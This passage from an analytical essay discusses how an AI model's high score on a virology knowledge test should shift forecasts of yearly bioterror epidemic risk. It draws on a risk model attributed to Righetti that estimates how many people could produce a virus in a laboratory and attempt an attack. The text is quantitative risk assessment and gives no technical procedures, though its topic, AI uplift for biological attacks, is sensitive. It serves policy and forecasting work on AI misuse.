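A sixth input, the number of deaths, turns this probability into expected harm. The table gives his central estimates for the three groups, in the order just described. The AI scenario assumes that models help people with both laboratory work and attack planning, and that nobody has added safeguards.

| Input | Today | AI scenario | Could an expert percentile inform it? |
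|---|---|---|---|
| $A$: people with the training and money | 150,000 / 20 million / 200 million | Same | No |
| $L$: share able to make a virus in a laboratory | 20% / 1% / 0.1% | 40% / 11% / 1% | Partly |
| $O$: share of those who would also overcome practical obstacles and avoid detection | 67% / 26% / 26% | Same | No |
| $R$: people per million who would try in a year | 0.3 / 0.03 / 0.01 | 0.3 / 0.06 / 0.02 | Only indirectly |
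| $E$: chance that an attack becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | No |
| Deaths if it does | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | No |

Righetti leaves $O$ unchanged even though the scenario includes help with planning. He expects AI to bring less capable people to this stage, which would roughly cancel out the benefit of better plans.

Righetti's simulations put the yearly risk at 0.15% today and about 1.0% in the AI scenario. The uncertainty is much larger than that difference, with 90% ranges of 0.02% to 1.4% for today and 0.15% to about 13% for the scenario. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave somewhat lower medians, 0.1% for today and 0.6% for the scenario. One reviewer was Kathleen Vogel, whose research on weapons programmes underlies much of the case for tacit knowledge. The reviewers had read Righetti's draft, which may have moved their estimates closer to his.

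Righetti used answers from the VCT survey to help set the inputs for his 1.0% estimate, so it is not independent support for the survey's 1.5%. The two estimates also cover different events. He counts epidemics with as few as 10,000 deaths, but only those caused by deliberate attacks by individuals and very small groups.

A YES on an expert-percentile question does not justify switching from 0.15% to 1.0%, because beating virologists on a written test meets neither the laboratory condition nor the planning condition in Righetti's AI scenario. The laboratory condition requires a randomised trial in which access to AI enables an extra 10% of people with science or technology degrees to complete the whole process of producing an influenza virus within three months. The planning condition depends on how a panel of judges rates attack plans.

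The percentile is most relevant to $L$, because good advice could help more people succeed in the laboratory, but it doesn't directly measure how many more would. The starting values are also very uncertain. Righetti's 90% range for people with bachelor's degrees runs from 0.1% to 4%, so even if he doubled his estimate after a YES, the new figure would lie well within the old range.

Respondents to the VCT survey thought few attackers would persist for long, but their answers imply that about 85% of successes among people with bachelor's degrees would come from those who kept going for at least six months. Troubleshooting advice could therefore matter most by helping people succeed before they give up. A test made up of isolated questions does not measure how much time the model's advice saves.

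Combining Righetti's estimates with the invented probabilities from the Bayes example gives a rough idea of how far a YES might move the risk. Multiplying his central estimates gives 0.16% a year, close to the 0.15% from his simulations. Suppose that, if the claim about novices is true, the chance of laboratory success doubles for everyone without a biology doctorate and nothing else changes. The risk would then be 0.20% a year. A forecaster unsure of the claim should average 0.16% and 0.20%, weighted by the probability they give it. In the second row of the table, the chance of success also doubles for people with doctorates.

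| Whose laboratory success doubles if the claim is true | Risk before the YES | After a YES with $q$ at 20% | After a YES with $q$ at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without a biology doctorate | 0.17% | 0.19% | 0.18% |
| Everyone | 0.21% | 0.27% | 0.22% |

A YES changes the forecast only slightly, even when it is a surprise. The change is larger if AI helps trained biologists as well as beginners, because trained biologists account for about three-quarters of the risk in Righetti's estimates for today. They are far fewer than beginners, but each is much more likely to succeed and more likely to try. A forecaster who thinks AI mainly helps trained people should therefore respond more strongly to a YES than one who thinks it mainly helps beginners.

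These figures would be too low if better advice also led more people to try. Righetti finds that higher success rates and more attempts reinforce each other. If about 10% of people with bachelor's degrees could succeed in the laboratory, expected deaths would rise from roughly 2,000 a year to just under 10,000. If instead one in a million of them tried each year, expected deaths would stay below 33,000. With both changes, they would exceed 100,000.

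News of a high score might affect $R$ in this way by convincing people that an attack had become feasible, but the score would not show how many people were convinced. Public records are also a poor guide, because they miss plots that people abandoned or that police never publicised. Righetti suggests that government agencies with access to private information may be better able to narrow this estimate.
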